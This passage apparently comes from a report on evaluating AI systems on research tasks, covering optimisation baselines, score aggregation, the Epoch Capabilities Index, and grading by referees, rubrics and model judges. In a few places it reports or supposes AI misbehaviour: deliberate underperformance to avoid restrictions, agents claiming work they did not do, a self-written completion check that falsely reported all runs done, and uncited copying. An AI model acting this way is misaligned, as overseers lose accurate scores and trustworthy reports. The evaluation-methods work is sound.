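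A 5% advantage can be large on some tasks. On circle packing, two of the strategies beat sampling by about 4%, while the best and worst results in the table above differ by only 0.15%. A researcher trying to set a record would value a 4% gain. On some tasks, sampling had also stopped improving when the comparison ended, while evolution was still improving, so a larger budget would probably have increased evolution's lead. The main runs used a small model, GPT-5 mini, and tests with other models showed that the size of the advantage depends on the model.

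In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) reply to Gideoni and colleagues that the simple baselines don't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any area, and do worse in the three areas Beck and colleagues tested. But their own alternative is also simple, because it just prompts the model for changes to the best solution so far, without the archives and selection rules of an evolutionary system. The dispute is therefore about which simple method to use as a baseline, and an evaluator can run both.

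### AlphaEvolve against conventional solvers

Some of AlphaEvolve's problems need no language model at all. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, wrote three of them as ordinary optimisation models and gave them to two general-purpose solvers, FICO Xpress and the open-source SCIP. They improved on five of AlphaEvolve's values:

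| Problem | AlphaEvolve | Conventional solver | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 circles in a square, sum of radii | 2.93794 | 2.93957 | 0.055% |
| 11 hexagons in a hexagon, side length | 3.93010 | 3.92485 | 0.134% |
| 12 hexagons in a hexagon, side length | 3.94192 | 3.94165 | 0.007% |
| 16 points in a plane, squared distance ratio | 12.88927 | 12.88924 | 0.0002% |
| 14 points in space, squared distance ratio | 4.16585 | 4.16578 | 0.002% |

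The goal in the distance problems is to minimize the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between points. Gideoni and colleagues' two sampling methods also found the improvement for 16 points.

Several of the researchers work for FICO, which sells Xpress. This matters for the broader claim because they chose problems that fit neatly into a solver, whereas Georgiev and colleagues had tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems of many kinds. It doesn't cast doubt on the solutions, which pass AlphaEvolve's own validation program.

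"Off-the-shelf" also understates the human contribution, since a baseline can look weak because somebody formulated the problem badly. In a follow-up, *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of writing the same polygon packing problem. One version included a rule that the centres of any two polygons must be at least a certain distance apart, which the other constraints already imply. Without this redundant rule, the number of instances for which the solver found any solution fell from 734 to 416 out of 750. Another rule, meant to save time by excluding mirror images and reordered copies, made the solution worse on 539 instances.

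The runs used modest compute. A typical run took up to 15,000 seconds, or about four hours, on a single processor thread, and the researchers kept the best result from several solver settings. For circles in a square, the solvers typically came within 1% of the best-known value in about three seconds, but 1% is a wide margin on problems where a new record may be an improvement of 0.05%.

*What GenAI Taught Us About the Future of Global Optimization* (INFORMS, 2026), by two of the researchers, argues that solvers have another advantage because they report a bound with each solution, while AlphaEvolve's heuristics leave the user "not knowing how much is left on the table". This is true in principle, but the bounds on these problems are loose. For 32 circles, a simple area argument limits the sum of radii to 3.19154, 8.6% above the new record. In most of the polygon problems with six or more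 pieces, the solver couldn't improve on the area argument.

Berthold and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary. When OpenEvolve worked on the 26-circle problem, its language model eventually wrote a program that called a conventional optimisation routine. To find out what the AI contributed, an evaluator can run the same routine without the evolutionary search and compare the results.

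### Why a score is only a lower limit on ability

If a system's solution passes a sound checker, the system can solve that problem. If the solution fails, the evaluator knows only that the system didn't succeed with that budget, harness and prompt. Operations researchers have mistaken the effect of a small budget for a weakness in the method. Several early papers concluded that simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end, was inferior to its competitors. Johnson explains that their settings had severely limited its running time, and that it did very well once later researchers let it run for much longer.

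AI systems can also do better with more attempts or a more useful prompt, as ShinkaEvolve did when it received expert hints. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that better prompts, a more customised approach or conventional numerical methods could further improve AlphaEvolve's records, and note that some earlier results had already been improved in this way.

A low score can reflect low effort as well as limited ability. In OpenFrontiers, several models gave up on research problems within minutes when the rules let them stop. A model might also deliberately do worse than it can, for example if it has learned that a high score leads to restrictions.

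The lower limit holds only if the checker is sound and the system didn't copy the answer. It applies to the whole procedure that produced the result, so a solution found once in 100 attempts shows what the system can do in 100 attempts, not what a user should expect from one. An average score is a less reliable lower limit, because a lucky set of runs can put it above the system's true average.

Plotting the score against the budget shows whether more of the same effort would help. In Oved and colleagues' experiments, the last doubling of the number of random samples raised the best score by 3.6% on Cloudcast but not at all on circle packing. More sampling would probably improve the Cloudcast score further but do little for circle packing.

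But a flat curve may reflect how the problem was posed rather than a lack of room for improvement. On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods all stopped at 0.3521, only slightly better than the earlier record of 0.3523. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to let the programs search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget.

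## Combining scores from many problems

An evaluator who has tested several systems on many problems usually wants one figure for each system. This is easy if all the problems share a unit that users care about. For example, a firm with ten depots can add up the kilometres in its ten delivery plans. But most benchmarks mix units, so the evaluator has to convert the scores before combining them, and the choice of conversion can decide which system wins.

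### One set of results, two winners

Suppose systems A and B attempt two tasks where higher scores are better. One evaluator divides each score by the best score on that task, and another divides it by a baseline's score. Both then take the arithmetic mean of the results.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1, raw score | 10 | 5 |
| Task 2, raw score | 1 | 1.9 |
| Mean after dividing by the best scores (10 and 1.9) | 0.763 | 0.75 |
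| Mean after dividing by the baselines (5 and 0.5) | 2.0 | 2.4 |

A wins in the third row and B wins in the fourth, although the results are the same, because dividing by a reference score gives each task a weight that depends on the reference. A is 5 points ahead on task 1 and 0.9 behind on task 2. Dividing by the best scores, as in the third row, gives A a lead of 0.50 and a deficit of 0.47. Dividing by the baselines gives a lead of 1 and a deficit of 1.8, because the low baseline on task 2 makes a point there count ten times as much as a point on task 1.

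Adding a third system can also reverse the order of A and B. If the third system scores 12 on task 1 and 0 on task 2, the best score on task 1 rises from 10 to 12, and B overtakes A by 0.708 to 0.680.

The geometric mean avoids both reversals. It is the nth root of the product of n scores, so A gets √(10 × 1) = 3.16 and B gets √(5 × 1.9) = 3.08. Dividing by references changes both means by the same factor, so A stays 2.6% ahead whatever the references are. But the geometric mean gives equal ratios equal weight, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as a rise from 50 to 100, which may not be what users want.

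### Failures and scores near zero

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to failures. If a system scores 50 on nine tasks and 0 on a tenth, its arithmetic mean is 45 but its geometric mean is 0. Recording the failure as 0.01 instead raises the geometric mean to 21, and recording it as 1 raises it to 34.

The shifted geometric mean reduces this effect. The evaluator adds a constant s to every score, takes the geometric mean, and subtracts s again:

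((x₁ + s)(x₂ + s) … (xₙ + s))^(1/n) − s.

With a shift of 10, the same system gets about 40 if the failure counts as 0 or 0.01, and 41 if it counts as 1. However, the choice of reference scores can again change which system ranks higher. With a shift of 1, A beats B by 0.75 to 0.73 when the evaluator divides by the best scores, but B beats A by 2.10 to 2.00 when the evaluator divides by the baselines. A larger shift brings the result closer to the arithmetic mean.

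When the score is a running time, a failed run has no obvious score. Dolan and Moré's *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* objects that researchers who average times often discard every problem on which any solver failed, which penalises the most reliable solvers. Suppose one solver takes 20 seconds on each of ten problems, while another takes 10 seconds on nine and fails on the tenth. If the evaluator drops the tenth problem, the second solver looks twice as fast.

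The evaluator could instead count the failure as a long running time, but must then choose how long, and that choice can change the ranking. A penalty of 100 seconds gives the rival an average of 19 seconds, which is better than 20, but a penalty of 120 seconds raises its average to 21. FrontierCO applies this kind of penalty when it counts a missing tour as a gap of 100%.

### Rank points and pairwise ratings

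Rank points do not depend on the units in which each task is scored. The evaluator ranks the systems on each task and awards points by place, putting any system that fails last. A narrow win earns as many points as a huge one, as it did in the scoring of the DIMACS final. A score just above zero also earns as many points as an excellent one if it takes the same place.

Rank points also depend on which other systems are included. Suppose systems P, Q and R attempt five tasks. They finish in the order P, Q, R on three tasks and Q, R, P on the other two. With two points for first place and one for second, Q beats P by 7 points to 6. If R is removed and each win earns one point, P beats Q by 3 to 2.

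Pairwise ratings start from the results of comparisons between two systems. In the Bradley–Terry model, each system has a strength, and the probability that P beats Q is

strength of P / (strength of P + strength of Q).

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. The systems don't all have to attempt the same tasks, as long as enough comparisons link them. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains that doubling a system's strength doubles its odds of winning against every opponent. Elo ratings, used in chess, express the same strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

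The model assumes that a single strength for each system can account for the results of every pairing. If P beats Q with odds of 2 to 1, and Q beats R with the same odds, then P should beat R with odds of 4 to 1. This can fail when systems have different specialities. If the systems rank P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q on three tasks, then P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each on two of the three tasks. The model gives all three the same strength, so it predicts even odds for every pair.

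A failure counts as a loss to any system that succeeded. If both systems fail, the evaluator must record a draw or omit the comparison. A system that wins every comparison has no finite rating, because a higher strength would always fit the results better. The model also doesn't remove the effect of other entrants. When every system attempts every task, the model ranks them by total wins, so Q again ranks above P if R takes part and below P if R doesn't.

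### Performance profiles

A performance profile shows how often a solver comes close to the best one, for every definition of "close". Dolan and Moré divide each solver's time on a problem by the fastest time that any solver achieved on it. If r(p, s) is that ratio for solver s on problem p, the profile is

ρₛ(τ) = (number of problems with r(p, s) ≤ τ) / (total number of problems).

At τ = 1, the solver's curve gives the share of problems on which it was fastest. At τ = 2, it gives the share on which the solver took at most twice the fastest time. For very large τ, it levels off at the share of problems the solver solved at all. A failure never counts as within a factor of τ of the fastest time, so nobody has to choose a penalty for it. With 100 problems, changing one result moves a solver's curve by at most one percentage point.

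Dolan and Moré compared four solvers on 44 problems in control and parameter estimation. LOQO was the fastest on about 61% of them but finished within four times the fastest solver's time on only about 70%. SNOPT was fastest less often but solved over 90%. A user might therefore choose LOQO for speed or SNOPT for reliability, a tradeoff that average solving times would not have revealed. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) describes performance profiles as still among the most widely used tools in continuous optimisation.

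The ratios need to mean something, which is a problem for gaps. A gap of 0.01% is ten times a gap of 0.001%, but few firms would notice the difference, and if the best system has a gap of 0, the ratio is undefined. Beiranvand, Hare and Lucet (2017), in *Best Practices for Comparing Optimization Algorithms*, recommend a different curve, the accuracy profile, when every solver gets the same budget, as in many AI evaluations. It shows the share of problems on which a solver gained at least a given number of digits of accuracy,

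−log₁₀[(final value − optimum) / (starting value − optimum)].

A solver gains one digit of accuracy by removing 90% of the starting solution's excess over the optimum, and two by removing 99%. If the optimum is unknown, the evaluator can use the best-known value instead, but a solver that matches it then appears to gain infinitely many digits. Beiranvand and colleagues therefore cap the number of digits, typically at about 16.

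### Removing one solver can reorder the others

Performance profiles measure every solver against the best one, so they can mislead about the rest. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, demonstrate this with three invented solvers and five problems, where lower values are better:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
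| Solver A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Solver B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Solver C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

Solver A comes within a factor of two of the best result on all five problems, C on three and B on two, so C looks better than B, by 60% to 40%. Without A in the comparison, B comes within a factor of two on all five problems and C still does so on three, so B leads by 100% to 60%.

The order changes because of problems 4 and 5. B is four times as fast as C on both, but neither comes within a factor of two of A's speed, so B's advantage over C doesn't count. Without A, B is the fastest on those problems, and its advantage counts.

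Gould and Scott first met the effect in real data, with three solvers and 207 least-squares problems. The solver ma97 was the fastest on 59% of the problems, and another, mi35, ranked last, with the lowest curve for every factor up to five. When they removed ma97 and redrew the curves, mi35 was better than the remaining solver for every factor up to ten. They recommend removing the leader and redrawing the profiles until only two solvers remain. A user who can't get the best solver, perhaps because of its price, needs to know which one is second.

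Data profiles avoid the problem by using fixed targets instead of the best competitor. They show the share of problems on which a solver reaches a given accuracy within a given budget, so adding or removing a competitor doesn't change the other solvers' results. An AI evaluator could likewise report the share of tasks on which each system comes within 1% of a reference result from a stated date, on a $20 budget. The evaluator still has to choose the 1% threshold, and should check whether 0.5% or 2% would change the ranking.

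### Equal differences and unequal steps

Readers often want to know how much better one system is than another, or whether progress is speeding up. Answering either question requires an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. *On Measurement Scales* traces this distinction, and the rules about which calculations each scale permits, to Stevens in 1946.

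A benchmark score may look like an interval scale without being one. Suppose a benchmark has 10 tasks that take an expert an hour, 80 that take a day and 10 that take a month. A system that can do only the hour-long tasks scores 10%. Learning to do the day-long tasks adds 80 points, and then learning to do the month-long ones adds 10. If the benchmark instead had 10 day-long tasks and 80 month-long ones, the first step would add 10 points and the second would add 80, although the systems would rank in the same order.

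*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) uses the example of FrontierMath's first three tiers, which contain 300 problems, so a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. The system may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that those 60 problems share. Even the ranking of two systems can be doubtful, because one may solve more of the easier problems and the other more of the hardest. Lizka has more confidence in measures with natural units, such as an agent's profits or the time people save by using AI.

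### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most prominent attempt to build a common scale for AI models is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the original method. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ)),

where Cₘ is the model's capability, Dᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty, αᵦ controls how steeply scores rise, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

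The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose αᵦ is 1 for two benchmarks, and one model scores 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one. Its capability is then one unit above the easier benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the harder one's, so the harder benchmark is two units more difficult. If another model was tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 50%, its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. It is therefore one unit more capable than the first model and should score about 88% on the easier benchmark.

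Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks in this way from 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old language benchmark, which gave GPT-5 a capability of about 2.65. The public index has since used a different scale, which puts GPT-5 at 150.

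Although the model is simple, its ranking broadly matches users' experience. Capability also predicts the logarithm of an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. The fit has an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for one well-known science benchmark alone.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. The choice of benchmarks can therefore change how models rank. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart,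 announced a new overall record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Lewis argues that the index, like other measures of AI capability, supports claims about the order of systems but not about the size of the gaps between them. The logistic curve is a convention, and other curves can also fit the scores. The choice of curve matters most for scores near 0% or 100%. Under the logistic curve, going from 99% to 99.9% is as large a step as going from 50% to 91%. Under the cumulative normal curve, another standard choice, the first step is 57% as large as the second.

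Perfect scores raise the same difficulty, because the logistic curve never reaches 100%. A program that converts scores into capabilities may have to treat 100% as something slightly lower, and choosing 99.9% instead of 99% changes the result by 2.3 units when αᵦ is 1. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a revision meant to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the revised index depends on this choice. Scores near zero also cause problems. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models yet do well.

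Lewis concedes that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same, and considers the changing set of benchmarks a bigger problem. The index shows progress speeding up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Many new mathematics and coding benchmarks appeared at about the same time, and they could explain the apparent acceleration because they separate models more sharply than older ones do. The method can distinguish better models from sharper benchmarks only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. Lewis calls the benchmark explanation far from conclusive, and Epoch AI found the same acceleration in two of three other measures.

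Time horizons show how much the choice of scale matters. Lewis gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, so in minutes, the step between them is larger than all the progress that led to Opus 4.5. Under Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into time horizons, the same step is about 0.24 units on their capability index, or roughly five months of progress at the average rate they estimate for leading models. Their R² is good evidence that the two measures order models similarly, but it doesn't show whether minutes or index units are closer to equal steps in ability.

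Lewis's objection is persuasive about the size of steps. GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is not necessarily the same size of improvement as Claude Fable 5.1's two-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. The index is still useful for ranking models that are far apart and for comparing models that took different tests.

### Choosing and testing a summary

The evaluator should first publish the full table of results, with one row for each run on each problem. Beiranvand and colleagues point out that readers can calculate averages from individual runs but can't recover the runs from averages. Readers who disagree with the summary can then use the table to calculate their own.

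The evaluator should choose the summary before seeing any results, because someone who has seen them could pick references that favour A or B. The right summary depends on its purpose. A firm that will use one solver for every job may want the total cost, while a firm that can't tolerate failures may care more about the share of problems solved. A laboratory that can run both A and B and check their answers doesn't need an overall winner, because it can keep the better answer on each task, with results of 10 and 1.9.

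The next step is to check whether the ranking stays the same under another reasonable summary, such as a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one, or with different references. If one system is at least as good on every problem and better on some, no sensible summary will rank it lower. Otherwise, the order may change. For A and B, the result to report is that A is better on task 1 and B is better on task 2.

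The evaluator should report uncertainty from both the choice of problems and chance variation between runs. Suppose two systems attempt 20 problems with five runs each, and one leads by 5 points on average. On a given problem, the difference between one run of each system varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The true difference also varies from problem to problem, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The variance of the average lead is then 10² / (20 × 5) = 1 from the runs plus 15² / 20 = 11.25 from the choice of problems, which gives a standard error of √12.25 = 3.5 points. The lead is less than one and a half standard errors, so it could easily disappear on another 20 problems of the same kind. Even 100 runs per problem would reduce the standard error only to 3.4 points. Counting only the variation between the original five runs would give a standard error of 1 point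 and make the lead look secure.

When a summary score has no simple formula for its uncertainty, a program can draw 20 problems at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and recalculate the ranking. After several thousand draws, the evaluator can report how often each system came first. The program should draw problems as a group if their results are likely to be related. Beiranvand and colleagues recommend at least 20 problems, and would call anything much smaller a case study instead of a benchmark.

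Uncertainty from the choice of test problems matters only for claims about other problems. A firm that tests two solvers on its own ten depots, and will use them nowhere else, needs to consider only the random variation between runs.

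## Judging research work that no program can check

Most research produces a text, such as a proof in ordinary prose or a paper about an experiment, so a person or a model has to judge it. Experts can referee the work as they would for a journal. They can also write a rubric beforehand, which lists the conditions the work must meet, and have a model grade the work against it. A model can also grade without a rubric, and any judge can compare the work with what a human produced on the same question.

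### Expert referees

First Proof began in February 2026 without referees, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). The organisers published ten problems, gave anyone a week to attempt them, and then released the human solutions. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some of the attempts "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". OpenAI, which had run an internal model on all ten problems, acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

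For the second batch, the organisers collected problems whose authors had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. The authors first tried their problems on several models, under terms that prevented the providers from keeping the data. This eliminated two problems, because the models found existing results that made them easy. The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves, gave the 39 solutions animal names, and sent each one to two or three specialists.

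The referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. The top two grades counted as a pass, so the boundary between passing and failing lay between minor and major revisions. For a solution with a mathematical error, the organisers told referees to ask for minor revisions only if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without further review.

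Together, the four systems passed seven of the ten problems. One system solved a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation in a new way that impressed the referees, while all four failed a problem in metric geometry. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best system's score as "six or seven" because some verdicts were borderline. With only ten problems, one such verdict changes the score by 10 percentage points.

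Expert refereeing is expensive. About 30 specialists met for two days, or roughly a day and a half of expert work per solution, whereas ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten solutions for $117. Although the organisers paid the referees, one organiser, Lauren Williams, described the work to Howlett as a "painful, thankless task".

Referees typically err by missing a gap in a convincing argument. This is more likely with AI proofs, which often cover routine steps in meticulous detail and the hardest one too quickly. On a probability problem, two systems relied on two lemmas that they attributed to earlier papers. The referees found neither lemma in those papers and constructed a counterexample to one of the lemmas. A referee who trusted the citations could have accepted an invalid proof.

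A single grade also hides faults unrelated to correctness. For a problem about Möbius bands, one system adapted a recent paper by Richard Schwartz without citing it, following it line by line in places and keeping its labels. A journal would probably have rejected the solution immediately, but it passed because First Proof's rules put every correct and comprehensible solution in the minor-revisions category or higher.

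First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores correctness, exposition and attribution separately. In the October results, ProofCouncil, a system that consults several models, produced nine correct solutions, up from seven in the earlier batch, while its cost fell from about $3,200 to $1,888. OpenAI's model rose from five to seven, and its cost fell from $117 to $36. The two batches used different problems, so easier problems could explain part of the improvement. On attribution, ProofCouncil cited earlier work adequately in seven solutions, compared with four for GPT-6 Astra, the model it is built on. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 made major errors in every solution it submitted, at a cost of about $2,000.

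Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, show that a combined score can hide an improvement, which is another reason to keep scores separate. When they added examples to a prompt for drawing diagrams, one small model's score for logic rose from 67.7 to 80.6, but its combined score fell.

The third batch also introduced negative scores to discourage wrong answers. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a missing one earns 0. If a system's answer has probability p of being correct, submitting it earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is better than leaving the problem blank only if p is above 50%. The penalty saves referees' time and rewards systems that can detect their own failures. Anthropic's system, Siege, left some problems unanswered.

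### Rubrics of necessary conditions

With a rubric, experts do much of their work before the test. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and state what each would have to achieve. This produced 15 problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them and to the task descriptions.

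An AI agent receives the original paper with its code and data, along with all the conditions it has to meet. It submits a new paper, its own code and the logs of its experiments. GPT-6 Astra then grades the submission on three groups of conditions:

- Integrity: for example, the numbers in the paper must match the logs.
- Completeness: the submission must include every required file and record.
- Sufficiency: the work must meet the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up.

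The judge grades every submission four times, and an item counts as passed if it passes at least three times. A submission is valid only if it passes every item in all three groups.

None of the 135 submissions from nine agents was valid, and 114 failed the integrity check. The 21 that passed came from GPT-6 Astra (11 of its 15), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). The most common faults were a mismatch between the paper and the code (90 submissions) and numbers that contradicted the evidence (85). In 68 submissions, the agent claimed to have done work that it hadn't.

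Agents often failed to notice their own omissions. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a completion check that used that program's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 out of 41 runs complete.

No submission passed, partly because the rule required meeting every item. In 128 submissions, the judge found that records such as a plan dated before the experiments were missing or inadequate. It faulted only 83 for not meeting the scientific targets, so the other 52 failed for different reasons. With a threshold of 90% of the items, GPT-6 Astra met the sufficiency conditions in four of its 15 submissions.

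Requiring a submission to pass every item also magnifies the judge's errors. The published judgments cover about 79 items per submission. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the items that a submission satisfies, and these errors are independent, a flawless submission passes all 79 only about 45% of the time (0.99^79).

Grading is cheap once the rubric exists. The judge needed 63 hours for work that had taken the agents 1,943 hours, and the same rubric can serve for any number of agents. The typical error is to miss a quality that nobody wrote down, or to reward its outward signs. To measure this, Lee and colleagues gave scientists three anonymised AI papers each and compared their criticisms with the judge's verdicts:

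| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What would you criticise as a reviewer? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it near the standard of your own paper? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The judge matched every criticism about the stated goal but fewer than half of those about quality and impact. One scientist complained that an AI paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The judge had passed both relevant items because the paper compared its method with earlier ones.

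These figures are based on the scientists' criticisms, so they measure how often the judge noticed a fault that an expert saw, but not how often it faulted work that an expert would have accepted.

### Model judges without reference solutions

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenProblemBench*, used AI models instead of experts as graders. They took 82 unsolved problems from the mathematics and theoretical physics literature and gave seven AI systems up to 12 hours for each, without internet access. Four models then independently graded every submission as solved, partly solved or unsolved. The graders had no reference solutions and were instructed not to fill in missing steps.

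GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, with 14.0% of the problems judged solved, and no other system exceeded 8%. The number of problems judged solved depended heavily on the judge:

| System | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Kimi K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
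| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

All four judges put GPT-6 Astra first, which is fairly good evidence that it did best. The order below first place is much less certain, partly because the four judges were also contestants. GPT-5.6 Sol was more generous than the other judges to the two OpenAI models and harsher on the other three systems in the table. It may favour arguments that resemble its own, or it may be better at finding faults in the other systems' work. We can't tell which from the table, because nobody knows which submissions are right.

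Model judges cost little, so Li and colleagues could afford 2,296 reviews. These judges typically err by accepting a well-written argument that has a gap in it. They can also be inconsistent. Zhou and Shbita report that on one benchmark, the same judge's scores for the same outputs varied by up to 2% between runs.

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) use model judges only to screen answers before people check them. They selected 500 questions that were clear, difficult and popular with readers from about three million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange. The judges, called validators, try to rule out wrong answers by checking facts and logic, and by reconstructing the question from the answer to see whether it matches the original. They can also repeat a judgement several times and require a majority or unanimous vote.

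Nobody can measure a validator's accuracy on questions without known answers, so Nie and colleagues tested theirs on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with an answer key. As models became more capable, their ability to recognise right answers grew faster than their ability to produce them. The same pattern held on a small set of solved Stack Exchange questions.

In the first results, the best model's answers passed validation on 15% of the questions, and human reviewers have confirmed some of these answers as correct. The 15% is therefore the share of answers worth having an expert check, whereas the 14.0% in OpenProblemBench is meant to estimate the share of problems solved.

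### Comparison with human work

A judge can also read two anonymous pieces of work on the same question, one by a person and one by an AI system, and choose the better one. This doesn't require an absolute standard, and the results can be used to compute pairwise ratings. However, the judge has to read twice as much, and somebody has to produce the human work, which may take months for a research paper and is impossible for a problem nobody can solve.

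Judges who compare two pieces of work often make the mistake of preferring the more polished one. A high win rate also doesn't establish that the work is right, because the better of two wrong proofs still wins its comparison. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, cite evidence that model judges can be swayed by the order in which they see two texts and can prefer their own writing. An evaluator can show each pair in both orders and record a draw if the verdict changes.

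The last row of the table of scientists' criticisms comes from an unblinded comparison, in which the scientists knew they were comparing AI papers with their own. First Proof could run a blind comparison by giving each human proof an animal name and mixing it in with the AI solutions. Because the organisers already have good reason to believe the human proofs are correct, this would also measure how often referees reject correct work.

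### When right answers are rare

Even a fairly accurate judge gives misleading results if almost all submissions are wrong. Suppose 1% of 1,000 submissions are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones:

| | Submissions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong | 990 | 49.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 58.5 |

The measured success rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate, and only 9 of the 58.5 accepted submissions, or 15%, are right.

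The evaluator can correct the rate if the judge's error rates are known. Let p be the true share of right submissions, t the share of right ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The measured rate is

m = p · t + (1 − p) · f.

Solving for p gives

p = (m − f) / (t − f),

or (measured rate − false-accept rate) / (true-accept rate − false-accept rate). In the example, this is (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%.

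When success is rare, the corrected rate depends almost entirely on f. An estimate of 4% for f would give a corrected rate of 2.2%, while an estimate of 6% would give a slightly negative rate, which is impossible. Estimating f from 200 wrong submissions leaves a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the success rate being measured. Reducing the resulting uncertainty in p to a quarter of a percentage point would take about 10,000 submissions known to be wrong.

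The error rates must also come from work similar to the work being judged. A judge that easily rejects a weak model's flawed proofs may accept a stronger model's, because the stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Error rates may differ between fields for the same reason. The formula corrects only the overall rate, so it can't identify which accepted submissions are right.

OpenProblemBench publishes no error rates for its judges, though its scores depend heavily on them. Suppose the judges accept 90% of right solutions. The formula then corrects GPT-6 Astra's score from 14.0% to 10.6% if they also accept 5% of wrong ones, to 5% if they accept 10%, and to zero if they accept 14%.

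The results for weaker systems in the same benchmark are somewhat reassuring. The judges accepted only 2.4% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's submissions. If they accept right solutions at least as often as wrong ones, their false-accept rate on that model's work can't be much above 2.4%. Applying a 2.4% false-accept rate to GPT-6 Astra would give a corrected rate of about 13%. But GPT-6 Astra's wrong solutions are probably more convincing, so its true rate could be well below that.

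The same judge is much more useful as a screen, which is how UQ uses its validators. In the example, an expert who reads only the accepted submissions has to check about 59 instead of 1,000 and still finds nine of the ten correct ones. The tenth is lost unless somebody also checks a sample of the rejected work.

### Judges that share their errors

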